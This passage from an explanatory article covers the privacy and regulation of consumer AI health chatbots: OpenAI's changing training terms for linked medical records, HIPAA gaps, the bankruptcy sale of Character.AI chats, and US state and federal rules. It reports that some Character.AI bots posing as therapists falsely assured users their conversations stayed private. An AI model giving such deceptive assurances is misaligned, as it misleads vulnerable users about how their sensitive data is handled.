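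Either way, the hospital and OpenAI each hold a copy. The hospital must protect its copy under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which covers health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. HIPAA doesn't cover OpenAI's copy because OpenAI received it from the patient or at the patient's request. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* confirms that the company doesn't offer a business associate agreement for the feature, the contract HIPAA requires when a company handles records on a provider's behalf. OpenAI may pass the data to contractors such as cloud hosts and customer service firms, which may use it only to do their work for OpenAI.

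Whether OpenAI can train its models on the result depends on how the patient shared it. If the patient used an ordinary chat, OpenAI can do so by default, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default, and Opting Out Is Harder* (2026). Users can turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, but that doesn't undo training that has already happened.

For linked records, OpenAI's terms became looser during 2026:

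| Terms in 2026 | Can OpenAI train on the linked record? | Can OpenAI train on chats that use it? |
|---|---|---|
| January | No | No |
| July | No | No, whatever the user's settings |
| November | No | Yes, unless the user has turned model improvement off |

The January terms applied to ChatGPT Health, the limited first version. OpenAI made the July promise when it launched the wider version, and repeated it in a version of the help page from September or later. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated November 19, contains the new terms. If a patient asks whether a potassium level of 5.9 is dangerous and ChatGPT repeats the number in its answer, the linked record stays out of training, but the conversation may be used. A patient who has never opened the settings has in effect agreed to that use.

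News articles about the launch are therefore out of date on this point. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI excluded health conversations from training by default, which was correct then.

OpenAI also removed much of the separation between health chats and other chats. In January, it kept health conversations in their own space, and ChatGPT couldn't use memories from them in other conversations. But people with access to that space had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, so in July OpenAI let ChatGPT use linked records in any conversation. ChatGPT can now also carry details from a health conversation into later chats on other subjects, unless the user turns its memory off.

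At the July launch, ChatGPT asked permission by default each time before using linked records. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. OpenAI lists "Always ask" and "Allow read actions" as narrower choices, so under the default ChatGPT can apparently consult the records without asking each time.

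If the patient disconnects the hospital account, OpenAI deletes the linked data, including the result, within 30 days. But anything ChatGPT has quoted from that data stays in the chat history until the patient deletes those conversations.

Courts and police may be able to obtain whatever remains. OpenAI says it may disclose personal data to meet a legal obligation, or when it believes in good faith that it has one. A court order can also require a hospital to hand over records. But the law gives conversations with doctors and lawyers some special protection. OpenAI's chief executive has acknowledged that conversations with AI have no equivalent protection, according to SuperAge, a health and longevity site. The site adds that nobody knows how OpenAI would respond if authorities asked for reproductive or mental health data.

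### What happens when the company is sold

OpenAI says it does not sell users' personal data, but that it may disclose the data "in connection with a business transaction." Both statements can be true, because the buyer of a company or one of its products normally gets the user accounts too.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI is one example. The company runs a platform where people chat with invented characters. It isn't a health service, but users have confided in characters posing as therapists and physicians about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

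Some of the chatbots told users that these conversations were private. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one that posed as a therapist during a test by two consumer groups: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A chatbot generates such assurances the same way it generates any other reply, and they don't change the company's terms.

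Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and put its assets up for sale. It argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous." The wording matters because US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company told customers it would not transfer their data. In that case, either the sale must fit the policy or the court must approve it after a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court, has had a chance to examine it.

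In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale, which included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Minors had registered more than 2.1 million of those accounts. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and it could resell the data.

The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company less than two weeks old when the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, an investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that the court also ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

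Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, up from its opening offer of $10 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai says the buyer will keep the platform running and that user information will move with it so people can still reach their accounts and chats. The company rejects calling the deal a sale of data to a data buyer. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The judge still has to approve the sale, at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

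Excluding minors meets one of the states' main objections, but it presumably depends on the ages the company has on record, so it would miss a child who gave a false birth date. The company also says the buyer is committed to its privacy standards. It doesn't say whether the final terms require the buyer to delete data on request, another issue the states raised in their objections.

The patient with the potassium result would be safest deleting the conversation before any sale, because deletion afterward may depend on terms the patient never agreed to.

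### Which US rules apply, and where they stop

The United States has no general privacy law, so protection depends on who holds the information and what they do with it. HIPAA covers what patients type into a chatbot their hospital runs for them, but not the same questions typed into ordinary ChatGPT.

The main federal rule outside HIPAA is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s Health Breach Notification Rule. It applies to companies that keep personal health records, which are electronic records that can draw health information from several sources and exist mainly for the individual's own use. The FTC's 2024 amendments made clear that the rule covers many health apps. Breaches include hacks and the sharing of data without a person's permission, and a company must notify the people affected within 60 days of discovering one.

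A chatbot linked to a hospital portal and a fitness tracker seems to fit that definition. It is less clear whether a single screenshot in an ordinary chat does. In either case, the rule does not stop a company from using the data in ways the user has agreed to, such as training. The FTC can also act against a company that breaks its published promises, so those promises have some legal force while they remain in its terms.

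Some states go further. In its November notice, OpenAI names Washington's My Health My Data Act and Nevada's consumer health data law, which both took effect in 2024. Under Washington's law, a company needs a person's consent to collect more health data than it needs to provide the service, and a separate signed authorization to sell health data. Residents can sue over violations. But the law doesn't treat a transfer in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes on the same obligations. Washington users of a company in Character.AI's position would thus keep more rights than users elsewhere would have had under the terms the attorneys general objected to.

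The advice itself falls under different rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Intent depends largely on what the maker claims, which probably explains why OpenAI writes that Health in ChatGPT "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." Explaining what a potassium test measures is general information, but a product sold to tell patients whether their own potassium level is a sign of kidney disease would probably be a device. A chatbot can explain the test and interpret a patient's result within a few messages, under the same disclaimer.

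In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on two kinds of software that it mostly doesn't regulate: low-risk wellness software, which encourages healthy habits and makes no claims about disease, and software that helps clinicians make decisions. The legal exemption for clinicians' software applies only if the user is a health professional who can check the reasoning, so a chatbot for patients doesn't qualify. A general-purpose chatbot that interprets a patient's own lab result fits neither category well, and its regulatory status depends heavily on how the company describes it.

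State laws also limit how a chatbot may present itself. Since January 2026, California has barred AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Illinois bars companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Nevada and Utah have laws on mental health chatbots, and California and New York require companies that offer AI companions to tell users they are talking to a machine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. California's ban addresses products like the "physician" characters on Character.AI. A chatbot that discloses that it is AI and then gives bad advice about chest pain would not violate the ban.

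### What the new health products promise

Four large companies announced consumer health products in the first three months of 2026. All four said at launch that the products would support medical care and not replace it:

| Product | Launch | Promise about data at launch | Position on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (OpenAI) | January | Separate space for health chats, and no training on them | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment |
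| Claude for Healthcare (Anthropic) | January | No training on the health data that users connect | Claude refers users to professionals for personal guidance |
| Health AI (Amazon One Medical) | January | HIPAA protections | Complements the patient's clinicians, and can book a visit with one |
| Copilot Health (Microsoft) | March | Health chats kept apart from other Copilot chats, and no training on them | Not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease |

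Amazon's product differs legally because One Medical is a chain of clinics, so HIPAA already applies to it as a health care provider. The other three promises depend on each company's own terms. OpenAI changed its terms twice within the year, so anyone about to link records to one of these products is better off reading the current terms than the launch announcement.

Claude for Healthcare is also the name of Anthropic's product for hospitals and insurers, which can use it under HIPAA contracts. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to organizations too. Because the names are so similar, a patient could easily assume the consumer versions have the same protection.

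The disclaimers about diagnosis are harder to reconcile with what the products do. OpenAI invites people to select a lab result and get help understanding what it means and how it has changed, which many patients would call interpreting their test. When the Florida man with the blood clot sued, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should not replace medical care, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Brings Medical Records Into ChatGPT*, citing CBS News. Ethan Goh, who directs an AI evaluation network at Stanford Medicine, expects the disclaimer to have little effect. In a comment that Smithsonian Magazine repeated, he says patients "are going to over-trust it" because OpenAI designed the product to "drive engagement."

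### Stricter rules or easier access

Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues for stricter privacy rules. Crawford told Healthcare Innovation in *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* that health data is some of the most sensitive information people can share, yet AI companies typically fall outside HIPAA. Each company therefore sets its own rules for collecting, using and sharing that data, Crawford notes in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). OpenAI's change of terms in November supports the argument, because records people had already linked could now be used in conversations covered by a different promise.

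Goh's warning about over-trust is also a reason to consider stricter rules on advice. If patients treat a chatbot as a diagnostic tool whatever its label says, regulators could judge it by that use and require evidence that it is safe for diagnosis.

One argument against requiring companies to prove a chatbot safe for every kind of personal medical question is that it could hurt people who have nobody else to ask. Some users turn to AI because they can't afford a visit or get an appointment. OpenAI argued in January that patients with scattered records "are left to navigate a complex healthcare system on their own." A company might find it cheaper to refuse personal medical questions than to prove its chatbot safe. People with a doctor could take their questions there, but others would be left with a web search or nothing.

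This is a serious objection to limits on advice, but a much weaker one to limits on data. A ban on selling health chats or training on them would not stop a chatbot from answering. OpenAI says it uses these conversations to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant," so a training ban could somewhat reduce quality. But from July until at least September, OpenAI offered Health in ChatGPT to free users without training on chats that used their linked records, so the service evidently doesn't depend on that training.

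People without a doctor lose the most if limits on medical advice stop a chatbot from answering, and they are also the least likely to have someone who will notice when its answer is wrong. How strict the limits should be therefore depends on how often the chatbot's advice is better than what these people would otherwise have. No study has yet measured this for Americans who go without care.
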